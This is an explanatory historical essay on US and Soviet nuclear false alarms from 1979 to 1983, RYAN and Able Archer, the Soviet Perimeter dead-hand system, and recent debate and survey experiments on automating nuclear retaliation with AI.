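Investigators traced the June alarms to a 46-cent chip in a small computer that formatted NORAD's warnings as messages and sent them to the other posts. The chip randomly replaced some zeros in the line-check messages with twos. A field that should have read 000 could become 002 or 200, and the receiving screen displayed the result as a number of missiles. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* points out that this does not account for every number, because replacing zeros with twos cannot produce 9,000 or 6.

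NORAD's own screen received its data by a different route, so it never showed the false missiles. NORAD also had no display of what it was sending to other posts, and its staff could learn of the error only when one of them telephoned.

A simple check on outgoing messages might have caught the fault. Suppose the main computer adds up the digits in each message and attaches the total. A field of zeros has a total of 0. If a chip then changes 000 to 200, the receiving computer calculates a total of 2 instead of 0 and rejects the message. This works only if the main computer calculates the total before the message reaches the faulty chip. NORAD later added a more powerful check of this kind, called a cyclic redundancy check.

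A contractor concluded from its analysis that the chip was the cause, but Brown wrote to Carter in July that NORAD could not make it fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside that sentence.

### Brzezinski's phone call

In his 1996 memoir, the former CIA director Robert Gates retold a story he had heard from Brzezinski. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to say the Soviet Union had launched some 250 missiles. Brzezinski wanted confirmation before he called the president, and told Odom to make sure Strategic Air Command was launching its planes. Odom called again to say the Soviet Union had launched 2,200 missiles. One minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say other warning systems showed no launches.

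The National Security Archive's 2012 posting dates the call to 9 November 1979. *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (Kimball 2019), which was updated after more documents were released, dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date fits the hour and the numbers better. The screens that night showed first 200 missiles and then 2,020, and Odom wrote that he had monitored the conference call. But Gates attributed the alarm to exercise tapes, which points to November, and Kimball also attributes it to a software simulation.

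If the call did take place in June, it shows how slowly a correction could reach senior officials. The duty officers had doubted the warning from the start, and NORAD had rejected it by 2:40. Odom probably learned of the alarm through the threat assessment conference, which began at 2:49. If so, the president's adviser was preparing to wake him about an attack that the warning centre had already dismissed.

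### Repairs and verdicts

NORAD built a separate test centre for $16 million, so its staff no longer had to run tests on the live system. It added a display of its outgoing messages and removed missile numbers from its line-check messages. The command posts kept a telephone line open between them. SAC's duty officers had been under orders to alert the bombers at any indication of attack. Under most conditions, they now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data first.

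Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had come nowhere near nuclear war in June. In their view, the system as a whole had worked because people had caught the machines' errors. They worried more about a real attack that began with stray data, because officers might still be looking for a fault when the missiles arrived. Brown told Carter that he had even less confidence in the computers after the June incidents, and that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause someone to ignore a real warning.

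The senators thought that slow purchasing rules, which also covered the military's payroll computers, had left NORAD with obsolete equipment. GAO disagreed and found no link between the rules and the false alarms, which it attributed to procedural errors and insufficient checks on outgoing messages. It blamed the system's wider problems on divided management and the order to use unsuitable computers. In 1985, GAO testified that false reports had continued even though NORAD had addressed their causes, and that the computers at NORAD and the other posts still did not process data identically.

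### Moscow's reaction

Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, sent Carter a message on 14 November 1979, after newspapers reported the first alarm. He called the incident "fraught with a tremendous danger" and was especially concerned by reports that Carter and other top officials had not known about it. In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom dismissed this as the opening of a propaganda campaign and wanted a sharp reply. NATO was about to decide whether to put new American nuclear missiles in Europe, and Odom feared the Soviets would use the alarm to turn public opinion against the missiles. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet policy, thought the Soviets had reason to worry. He wrote that such false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

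The American reply in December called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable". But Carter's own note on Brown's memo shows that nobody had told him about the alarm at the time, which was the point that troubled Brezhnev most. Moscow answered that its concern had been "profound and natural", and Soviet diplomats raised the subject again after the alarms of June 1980.

Soviet anxiety mattered for crisis stability whatever the motive for the message. Starting bomber engines protects the bombers if an attack is coming, but it can also look like preparation to attack. In June 1980, reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their own warning systems and respond, starting a chain reaction. A defence official gave no assurance that they would not, but said he hoped the Soviets had safeguards as good as the American ones.

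### Did the safeguards work?

Brown maintained that human safeguards left no chance of an irreversible step. The strongest evidence is that people rejected all the false warnings of November and June within minutes, and that nobody called a missile attack conference. Everything the military did could also be undone, since crews could shut down their engines and planes could land.

The Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan came to a less reassuring conclusion in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which compares two theories about organisations that run dangerous technology. According to high reliability theory, good design, backup systems, strict training and learning from mistakes can make serious accidents extremely rare. The sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accident theory predicts that accidents will eventually happen in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and whose processes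 move too fast for people to intervene. Adding a safeguard makes such a system more complicated and can create a new way for it to fail.

Several measures meant to improve the American warning system caused false alarms or made them worse. NORAD sent line-check messages to make its communications more dependable, but a faulty chip turned them into reports of an attack. Test software intended to improve the warning system also caused a false alarm. The conference of 3 June, which was supposed to end a false alarm, led to a command plane taking off.

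Sagan also doubted that the organisations had learned enough. He argued that officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or a wrong tape, when the deeper problem was how they had designed parts of the command system. He thought the outcome could have been worse if the Soviets had been testing missiles at the time, or if a political crisis had made officers more nervous. A missile test at the same time was quite possible, since the Soviet training launches that led to a threat assessment conference came only eleven weeks before the chip failed. If the two had coincided, the satellites would have shown real launches while the screens showed 200 missiles.

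The record supports Brown's account of what happened and Sagan's account of what could have happened. The June error was easy to recognise because the numbers were absurd and differed from post to post. In November the screens all showed the same attack, designed to be realistic, and only the direct sensor data revealed that it was false. Neither alarm came during a military confrontation, when officers would have had more reason to believe it. The alarms also do not show how a president would respond to a false warning, because none reached him in time for him to act.

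## 1983: the Soviet satellite alarm and the war scare

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union had a false alarm that began with a satellite. The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 had begun in the computers behind the satellites and radars, which themselves worked properly. The Soviet alarm came when tensions were already high. On 1 September, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and NATO was about to deploy new American missiles in Western Europe, including the Pershing II, which Soviet leaders believed could reach Moscow within minutes.

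### A shallow view of Montana

Soviet early-warning radars ringed the country and could give leaders as much as 15 minutes to respond to an attack. Soviet engineers built infrared warning satellites called Oko ("eye") to extend that time to about 30 minutes. American warning satellites orbited 36,000 km above the equator, where they stayed over the same spot on the ground. Oko satellites flew in long elliptical orbits that came as low as 600 km. RussianSpaceWeb attributes this difference to Soviet technological difficulties. Nine Oko satellites monitored the American missile fields in turn.

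Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out what probably caused one of these satellites to give a false alarm. From high above northern Europe, the satellite viewed the United States at a very shallow angle, near the edge of the Earth's disc. Its designers chose this angle to make missile plumes stand out. Sunlight reflected from the ground passed through a great deal of air on its way to the satellite, and the air absorbed much of the infrared, whereas a missile soon climbed above most of the atmosphere.

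High cloud could defeat this design, because light reflected from it passes through much less air. Cloud normally scatters sunlight in every direction, so little of it reaches any one place, but at certain angles cloud can act like a mirror. Near the autumn equinox, the sun, the satellite and the missile fields could line up in a way that produced such reflections. Forden and colleagues calculated that the satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was in line with the sun and Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana when the alarm sounded. They could only guess that there was high cloud over Malmstrom.

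The Soviet response fits this explanation. The next year, the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite in a fixed position over the eastern Atlantic as a backup. It viewed the same missile fields from a very different angle, so a single reflection would not dazzle both satellites.

### What Petrov saw and reported

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command that night at the bunker near Moscow where staff checked the satellites' warnings. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was a software engineer who spent most of his time refining the programs for Oko, which had entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready. Shortly after midnight a siren went off and the word "LAUNCH" appeared on a red screen. Intel Today's *On This Day* (2025) quotes Petrov as recalling that he "just sat there for a few seconds". The computer reported one missile, then another,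 and eventually five.

Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. He believed the United States would start a nuclear war only with a massive attack, not with five missiles, and he distrusted the new satellites.

Physics Today adds that the ground radars, which he trusted more, showed nothing unusual. But they could detect an American ICBM only during the last 15 minutes or so of its flight, so for the first 15 minutes they would have shown nothing even if the attack were real. Waiting for them would have used up all the extra warning time that Oko provided.

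Some made-up numbers show why the small count of missiles was better evidence. Suppose Petrov initially thought a fault ten times as likely as an attack, and that half of all faults but only 2 per cent of real attacks would show five missiles or fewer. A count that low is then 25 times as likely from a fault as from an attack, which raises the odds of a fault from 10:1 to 250:1. The weak point is the 2 per cent figure, which depends on knowing how the Americans would attack. A small strike aimed only at the leadership in Moscow might have looked much like the alarm he dismissed.

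The four later reports added little evidence to the first, because the same sunlight was probably reflecting off several clouds. Officials then investigated Petrov's conduct. He believed they wanted to blame him to avoid admitting that the system had gone into service with flaws.

### Did he prevent a war?

The Conversation published a popular version of the story in which Petrov broke protocol by not informing his superiors and averted a panicked retaliation. NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* more carefully states that he reported a false alarm and that this may have prevented all-out nuclear war.

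Petrov's superiors knew about the alarm. The historian Simon Miles writes in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that the General Staff accepted Petrov's conclusion immediately. Petrov remembered the General Staff calling him for more information, so Forden and colleagues think the computers may already have forwarded the alarm automatically.

Petrov could not have launched anything himself. His report went to the command centre of the early-warning forces, then to the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff, and only the political leadership could authorise a nuclear strike. Officers at each level could have rejected the alarm, and they had practice doing so because false alarms were fairly common. They also had reason to discount a report of so few missiles. Even two decades later, Podvig (2002) concluded in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* that the system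 could detect a massive attack but could not be relied on to detect individual launches.

A more basic objection to the popular version is that the Soviet Union had built its forces mainly to ride out an attack and then retaliate. If its leaders had followed that plan, they would at most have responded to a satellite alarm by issuing a preliminary command to make the forces ready. They would not have launched until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory.

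Some American evidence makes this less certain. *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a secret review for the White House by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1990), estimated that 95 per cent of Soviet silo missiles could launch within several minutes. In most Soviet simulations of an American first strike that did not come as a surprise, these missiles left their silos before the American warheads landed. Soviet forces therefore practised launching early, even if their leaders intended to wait. Forden and colleagues consider it unclear what arrangements for authorising a launch were in place that night.

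Petrov probably did not prevent a war on his own, but his judgement mattered. Oko's designers were proud that a computer, not a person, determined whether a signal was a launch. The computer was wrong, and Petrov overruled it without knowing what his superiors would do. Had he confirmed the alarm, they could have dismissed it only by rejecting both the computer's result and the judgement of an expert who helped maintain the system. Even a preliminary command could have been dangerous, because American intelligence might have detected Soviet forces preparing to fire.

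### Pershing II and Soviet decision time

By 1983, Oko and two new long-range radars had roughly doubled the warning the Soviet Union could expect of an ICBM attack. The Pershing II threatened to cancel this gain. The board gave these estimates of Soviet warning time:

| Attacking missile | Before the new sensors | With the new sensors |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM from the United States | about 13 minutes | about 30 minutes |
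| Submarine missile | 5 to 15 minutes | a little over 15 minutes |
| Pershing II from West Germany | not yet deployed | about 8 minutes, by Soviet calculations |

The eight-minute figure assumed that the Pershing II could reach Moscow, but its range of 1,800 km was too short from its planned bases. Warsaw Pact sources credited it with a range of 2,500 km, an accuracy of 30 metres and a warhead that could penetrate the ground, which would have made it a threat to the leaders' bunkers. General Yurii Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile defence forces, called the new missiles a "cocked pistol to Moscow's temple". Soviet specialists at a conference in January 1983 spoke of an even shorter flight of five to six minutes, and The Strategist's *America's greatest intelligence failure?* gives the same figure for a flight to Moscow.

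Soviet planners mistakenly believed the longer range, so they thought they had less time. In exercises, where crews were expecting the order, some silo missiles took up to three minutes to launch after receiving it. That would leave five of the eight minutes to confirm the warning, reach the leaders, get a decision and send the order. A missile that could kill the leaders before they responded also lowered Schelling's threshold for striking first, because being struck would do more harm.

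When time was very short, the general secretary might have to order a launch alone. In the autumn of 1983 the general secretary was Yuri Andropov. His kidneys failed in late September, and he was making policy from his sickbed. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff, publicly asked whether such leaders could act in time. The board thought he might have been hinting at pre-delegation, which means giving subordinates advance authority to use nuclear weapons. Soviet engineers were also developing Perimeter, a system for retaliating even if the leadership was dead.

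### RYAN: looking for signs of an attack

Soviet leaders also wanted to learn of an attack before any missile was launched. In May 1981 Andropov, then head of the KGB security and intelligence service, told its officers that the new American administration was preparing for war and might strike first. The programme to detect such preparations was called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". It combined a computer model with reports from officers abroad.

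According to the board, the KGB began developing the model in the 1970s. About 200 employees kept its database of 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors up to date. American power had a fixed score of 100. The model's experts considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 and preferred 70, while a score below 40 meant dangerous inferiority. By 1984 the Soviet score was 45.

Even an accurate score would have been a poor guide to whether an attack was coming. The model compared the two countries' overall strength, and the KGB's analysts assumed that the United States might strike if it had decisive superiority. The number of Soviet weapons that would survive an attack mattered more for deterrence. The board cites American simulations in which Soviet forces, after a surprise attack, could deliver about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads their military plans required. Those roughly 1,500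 warheads would still have been enough to devastate the United States. Ogarkov wrote, four days before Petrov's alarm, that a country under attack would always keep enough weapons to inflict "unacceptable damage".

The board suspected that the model appealed to Soviet leaders because most had trained as engineers and because it seemed to reduce a confusing balance of power to a number. But the board could not tell how much the scores influenced the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, and found no sign that the model was tied to military plans.

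In February 1983 the KGB told its offices in NATO countries to report every two weeks on preparations for a nuclear attack, even if they had found nothing new. According to Miles, the signs they were to look for included unusually full car parks at government buildings, blood drives, mass slaughter of livestock and museums moving their collections to safety.

Officers in London did not believe that an attack was imminent, but they sent what Moscow asked for. Headquarters praised one report, about a local campaign for blood donors, as especially interesting. In March 1984 the officers sent a British newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". KGB field reports usually left out their specific sources, so a reader in Moscow could not tell that this one came from a newspaper. The board called the result a "self-reinforcing cycle",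 in which frightened leaders demanded more reports and the reports frightened them further. Brian Morra, interviewed on SpyCast (2026), traces the problem to RYAN's starting premise that the West would strike first. The KGB asked its officers only when and where.

A long list of indicators will produce alarming findings even in peacetime. The final version of RYAN's list, from 1986, had 292. If each independently had a 1 per cent chance of appearing for an innocent reason in any two weeks, the chance of at least one appearing would be 1 − 0.99²⁹², or about 95 per cent, and on average about three would appear. A summary of only the positive findings would look worrying all year round, whether a KGB officer or an AI system wrote it. Analysts also needed to know how often indicators such as blood drives appear when nobody is planning a war. Regular reports of nothing unusual might have helped,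 but the London office often failed to send them.

Historians disagree about how much of RYAN was working in 1983. Miles considers it still a research project then. He quotes Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, telling East German colleagues that October that the "central and fundamental decisions" had yet to be taken. In August 1984 the Stasi, East Germany's security service, still recorded the subject of a meeting with the KGB as the "RYAN problem" (Stasi 1984). But the Wilson Center Digital Archive dates the KGB's worldwide collection effort to 1981. These accounts are compatible if officers were already gathering reports while the computer system to analyse them was unfinished. In that case the reports could have alarmed people in Moscow, but it is much less likely that a computer's output could have set off an attack.

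### Able Archer

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The exercise was bound to resemble some of the preparations the KGB was looking for, because the February instructions had named nuclear consultations within NATO as a likely stage in preparing an attack.

According to *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015), the 1983 exercise also introduced new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons and a move between wartime headquarters. In the larger series of exercises that included Able Archer, 170 flights had brought 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under radio silence. The board reported that messages sent before Able Archer simulated a move from normal readiness to general alert, and that some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars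 carrying realistic dummy warheads.

The board called the Soviet military reaction unparalleled in scale. Soviet forces moved nuclear weapons to combat units by helicopter, put air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert, and flew more than 36 intelligence missions. They suspended other flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. The board had "little doubt" that the Soviets were genuinely worried, and thought at least some of their forces were preparing to pre-empt or answer an attack. But it said the depth of their concern was hard to gauge, and that American intelligence had seen no large-scale preparations for war.

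Miles argues that Soviet leaders never thought the exercise was cover for an attack. He draws on archives from across the Warsaw Pact and on interviews with former Soviet officials. East German officers knew the scenario beforehand and wrote that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the international situation. A Stasi spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. Soviet officers monitored the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear release network and believed they would recognise a real order. The Politburo discussed only domestic matters at its first meeting after the exercise, on 15 November. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a Politburo member, later said that the exercise had never come to his attention.

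Miles also points out that the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise moved on to simulated nuclear use, and argues that frightened leaders would have kept the alert going. That argument is weaker than it seems, because the suspension of flights lasted another day according to the board's dates.

The evidence on both sides has gaps. Much of the evidence for a near-war comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British. He remembered an urgent telegram from Moscow on 8 or 9 November about an alert at American bases, but no one has found a copy in the archives. Miles had to work largely without the KGB's files, and East German officials may not have known everything their Soviet counterparts feared. Former Soviet officials also had reason to deny that they had panicked. Even so, Soviet leaders seem unlikely to have come close to a pre-emptive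 strike without the Politburo discussing it then or soon afterwards. The evidence for a general fear of attack, and for unusual precautions by some Soviet forces, is much stronger.

American intelligence had dismissed even that fear, concluding in a May 1984 estimate that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict". The board mainly criticized analysts for settling on one explanation without weighing the consequences of being wrong. Suppose they saw only a one in five chance that the fear was real, but thought wrongly dismissing it would be ten times as harmful as wrongly believing it. The expected harm would then be 0.2 × 10 = 2 for dismissing it and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for believing it. On those numbers, the United States should have acted as though the fear was real, even though it probably was not.

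Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, did not have this guidance when he learned of the Soviet alert in November. He advised against raising the alert level of Western forces in response. The board called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". Jones and colleagues think it may have ended the war scare. If Miles is right, the Soviet alert would have ended anyway, but a Western alert would have given Soviet officers an actual military move to report, in addition to blood drives and newspaper stories.

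President Reagan took Soviet fears more seriously than the estimate did. On 18 November, a week after the exercise, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that the United States ought to tell them it had no such intention. In June 1984, after the CIA's director sent him a memorandum on Soviet military activities during the scare, Reagan called the events "really scary".

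## Automatic retaliation: the Soviet Perimeter system and later proposals

A country's missiles can survive a nuclear attack and still be useless if nobody is left to order their launch. Strategists use the term "decapitation" for an attack meant to kill the leaders who could give that order. In the early 1980s, Soviet leaders feared that American Pershing II missiles could carry out such an attack within minutes. By then, Soviet engineers had been working for years on Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, a system for getting a launch order to the surviving missiles after the leaders were dead. Work began in 1974, according to *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, a student paper by Beudot that draws heavily on the journalist David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009).

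Some Soviet officials doubted that the country could retaliate even if its leaders survived. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a study for the Pentagon (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), reports a 1993 interview with Viktor Surikov, a former deputy director of a Soviet missile research institute. Surikov said that well-informed leaders did not trust the command links, launchers and missiles to survive an attack and respond effectively. In his view, this was the main reason the Soviet Union planned to strike first in a crisis.

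It was also uncertain whether a leader would give the order. A general interviewed for the same study recalled a 1972 exercise in which Leonid Brezhnev had to push a button. Brezhnev "trembled" and asked his defence minister whether it was definitely an exercise, according to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009).

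### From activation to launch

In a crisis, the General Staff would first switch Perimeter on. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, describes a "fail deadly" message to a special radio station near Moscow. The message contained part of the codes that unlocked the missiles, which the General Staff normally withheld so that lower ranks could not launch without permission. Once the station had these codes, it could issue its own launch order.

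Sensors would then monitor Soviet territory for nuclear explosions. In a 1992 interview quoted in Grunge's *Inside Russia's Doomsday Machine*, General Varfolomei Korobushin said the trigger was a combination of light, radioactivity and overpressure (the sudden rise in air pressure from a blast). Surikov and Hoffman also mention seismic sensors, which detect ground shaking.

If the sensors detected explosions, the system would check whether its links to the General Staff still worked. If they did, the commanders were presumably alive and could decide for themselves; if not, authority passed to duty officers in a deep bunker. Hoffman, quoted in Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*, describes such bunkers as hardened concrete globes. Beudot puts the crew at three.

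The officers could then launch the command rockets, which carried radio transmitters. Blair writes that these rockets sat in silos or on trucks and would fly over the Soviet missile fields for about 30 minutes, sending a launch signal directly to the nuclear missiles, which would fire without any action by their crews. This removed a source of delay, because many officers in earlier exercises had tried to telephone headquarters to confirm a launch order.

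The Soviet Union tested the relay on 13 November 1984. A simulated war room in Leningrad activated the radio station, which sent a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket took off and passed the order to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a target area in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both launches, 40 minutes apart, and at first saw nothing unusual in them.

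A broken communications link prevents a launch in an ordinary command system, because the order cannot get through, but it became one of the conditions for launching when Perimeter was switched on.

### How automatic was it?

Most of the public evidence about Perimeter comes from interviews with former Soviet officers and engineers, who disagree about how much the bunker crew had to decide. Blair interviewed people who had designed and operated the system, and American officials confirmed key details. He concluded that a small team only had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was totally automated.

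Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet missile forces who helped develop Perimeter, thought the crew had a real choice about whether to launch. Beudot reports, from Hoffman's book, that Yarynich considered the officers a last layer of sanity and thought they might refuse to launch even during a nuclear attack, since retaliation would be pointless if half the world was already gone.

Surikov contradicted both men. He said he and his staff had designed an automatic trigger that would launch the command rockets if the leaders were dead or out of contact. His director and the Communist Party's secretary for military industry approved it. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, then rejected it on Korobushin's advice, and the trigger "was never realized". Yet the interviewer, John Hines, had first heard of the system from Korobushin. Hines wrote up Surikov's interview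 from notes, so the exact wording may not be Surikov's.

The accounts are easier to reconcile if the Soviet Union deployed the command rockets and the bunker crews but never let the sensors launch the rockets on their own. The 1984 test cannot settle this because there was no nuclear explosion for the sensors to detect. It showed only that an order could pass from the radio station to a rocket and on to a missile.

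Perimeter's present condition is also uncertain. Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia was still spending lavishly to modernise it. In the 2009 ABC News report *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, the journalist Nicholas Thompson said that it was in place but on lower alert. His own article quotes the analyst Pavel Podvig calling it "just another cog in the machine". Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces, has since said that it is functioning and has been improved, but Warrior Maven notes that he did not clarify either claim.

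### Emergency rockets and pre-delegation in the United States

The United States also had command rockets. From the 1960s until 1991, its Emergency Rocket Communications System included a few Minuteman missiles that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. If other links failed, a crew could load a launch order into a transmitter and launch the missile to broadcast the order to the nuclear forces. No sensors triggered the rockets, and the crews who received the order still had to check it and launch their own weapons. The system could not order a launch itself if the president was killed.

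The United States relied on pre-delegated launch authority. The conditions Blair lists for its use resembled Perimeter's and included signs of nuclear explosions on American soil and loss of contact with national leaders. He dates these arrangements from the 1950s to at least the mid-1980s and presumed in 1993 that they were still in effect.

Blair (2014) describes declassified documents, obtained by the journalist Eric Schlosser, in which successive US presidents gave conditional launch authority to senior and mid-ranking generals and admirals. According to other documents Schlosser obtained, a small number of Soviet weapons could kill the US leadership and destroy its means of sending orders. The United States therefore faced the same problem as the Soviet Union. Blair thinks the Soviet Union chose machinery because giving generals such authority was unacceptable in its centralised political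 system.

The difference is smaller if Yarynich was right about the bunker crew, because Perimeter then also delegated the decision to officers. But an American general with delegated authority might still have had staff and reports from several places to help him decide, while Perimeter's crew would have had a few indicators and no contact with their superiors. On the other hand, pre-delegation put more people in a position to start a nuclear war by mistake or without permission, and Perimeter's crew could not do so until the General Staff switched the system on.

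### A reason to wait

Perimeter's defenders argue that it made a crisis safer by allowing leaders to wait. In an interview for *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009), Yarynich explained that leaders with an ambiguous radar signal could turn the system on and do nothing else. They could stand it down if the signal turned out to be a flock of geese, and it would retaliate if the signal was an attack. A nuclear explosion on one's own territory is also much easier to confirm than a missile launch on another continent.

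A second Soviet source, Zheleznyakov, told Thompson that Perimeter's purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads" who might want to launch early, according to an extract in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a leader thinks that starting a war on a false alarm would be as bad as failing to retaliate against a real attack, and assigns each a loss of 100. If he could not retaliate after waiting, he should launch once he thinks the attack is more likely than not to be real. Now suppose Perimeter has a 90 per cent chance of retaliating for him. Waiting then has an expected loss of 10 × *p*, where *p* is the probability that the attack is real, while launching has an expected loss of 100 × (1 − *p*). He should now wait unless *p* exceeds 100/110, or about 91 per cent.

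The argument applies to only one motive for launching early, the fear of being unable to retaliate. Perimeter could not save any cities or missiles, so a leader who wanted to destroy American missiles before they took off would have had as much reason to strike first with the system as without it. Surikov told Hines that American analysts had found an enormous difference in the damage the United States would suffer depending on whether it struck first, and Soviet planners could do the same calculation for their own country.

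There is also little evidence that Perimeter changed Soviet leaders' plans. Beudot presents it as a departure from launch on warning, but Blair writes that the Soviet Union also adopted launch on warning. Yarynich and Zheleznyakov explained what the system was meant to achieve, but no known document shows a leader deciding to wait because of it.

### Objections to a dead hand

The best-known objection, that a doomsday machine cannot deter an attack if it is kept secret, comes from Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds such a machine and fails to announce it in time. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) takes its title from the film and applies the objection to Perimeter. The Soviet military did not tell even the country's chief arms negotiator, Yuli Kvitsinsky, about the system.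 When Thompson told James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, that the Soviet Union had built such a device, Woolsey said he hoped they had been "more sensible than that".

If American planners had believed that a surprise attack had a 90 per cent chance of preventing any order to retaliate, they would have put the chance of retaliation at 10 per cent. If Perimeter worked 80 per cent of the time, the true chance would have been 82 per cent (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8). A system the planners did not know about could not have deterred them, even though it would have destroyed the United States in response. But secrecy does not defeat Yarynich's argument that Perimeter made Soviet leaders more patient, because only those leaders had to know about it.

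A more serious problem is that the conditions for launching were not independent. A single nuclear explosion near Moscow, whether from an accident or a limited strike, could have set off the sensors and cut the links to the General Staff at the same time. The system would have been most likely to be on during a crisis, when forces on alert are also most prone to accidents. Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch could not be known but was clearly higher in a crisis.

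The officers in the bunker were the remaining safeguard. Hoffman worried that a well-drilled crew would press the button once the conditions on their short checklist were met. Yarynich hoped they might refuse, but the more freedom they had to do so, the less certain retaliation would be, and the less a leader could rely on Perimeter when deciding whether to wait.

Automatic retaliation also makes a war harder to stop. An attacker who had struck by mistake, or who wanted to stop after a few warheads, could try to explain this to a surviving leader. A system triggered by sensors would not respond to an explanation, and the bunker crew would have lost contact with anyone who could negotiate. Once the command rockets had sent their signal, no one could call the missiles back.

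### A proposal for an American dead hand

In August 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, published on the American defence website War on the Rocks, that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), their reasoning was that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater nuclear drones leave less time to respond to an attack, so an enemy might hope to cripple American command before the United States could retaliate. They repeated the argument in a later article.

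Very few scholars support automating the decision to launch. Even Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who argued in 2021 that AI could strengthen nuclear stability, wanted a human to control the targeting and use of nuclear weapons. Critics of automation point out that there is almost no data from real nuclear wars to train an AI system on. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) add in *Delegating Destruction* that machine-learning systems are harder to understand than fixed-rule systems such as Perimeter, and could make errors that fixed rules would avoid.

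In War on the Rocks in 2024, Michael Depp and Paul Scharre similarly objected that automated systems often lack the contextual understanding that led Stanislav Petrov to dismiss the Soviet satellite alarm of 1983.

This objection applies most strongly to a system that acts on warning data. If such a system had controlled Soviet missiles in 1983, it might have launched them when sunlight on clouds set off a false alarm. A system that waited for nuclear explosions, as Perimeter was supposed to, would not have responded to that alarm. But waiting for explosions would not save the missiles in silos, and the United States already has submarines that can survive an attack. An American dead hand of this kind would be useful only if nobody with authority could get an order to the submarines. Adding protected command posts and radio links would address the same weakness and leave the decision to a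 person.

### Automated threats

Perimeter was a defensive system, intended to answer a nuclear attack. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) warn that a government could also use automation to make nuclear threats while it seized territory. A threat of nuclear war to keep NATO out of a conventional conflict is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite retaliation. That risk would not stop a computer from launching. A leader who hands the decision to one resembles a driver in a game of chicken who throws his steering wheel out of the window, so that only the other driver can prevent a crash.

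Three survey experiments tested this idea. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, Putin kept control of the decision. In the other, Russian AI systems would launch automatically if they detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

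The first experiment, in September 2023, randomly assigned 800 British citizens to one of the two versions. The second, in February 2024, did the same with about 1,060 people but dropped a sentence stressing that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The third, in October 2024, showed both versions in random order to 117 British members of Parliament (MPs). The table shows the effect of automating the threat.

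| | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant change (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower | No significant change | About 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant change (28.2% against 26.3%) |

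In the first experiment, 20 per cent of people strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 per cent for the other version. But between 42 and 47 per cent supported defying Putin in both versions.

The MPs' answers are harder to explain. They thought Russia was about equally likely to carry out either threat, but were less willing to defy the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters if the threat was unprecedented. The effect was also modest. Nine percentage points in a group of 117 is about ten people, and the average shift on the full seven-point scale was 0.18 points.

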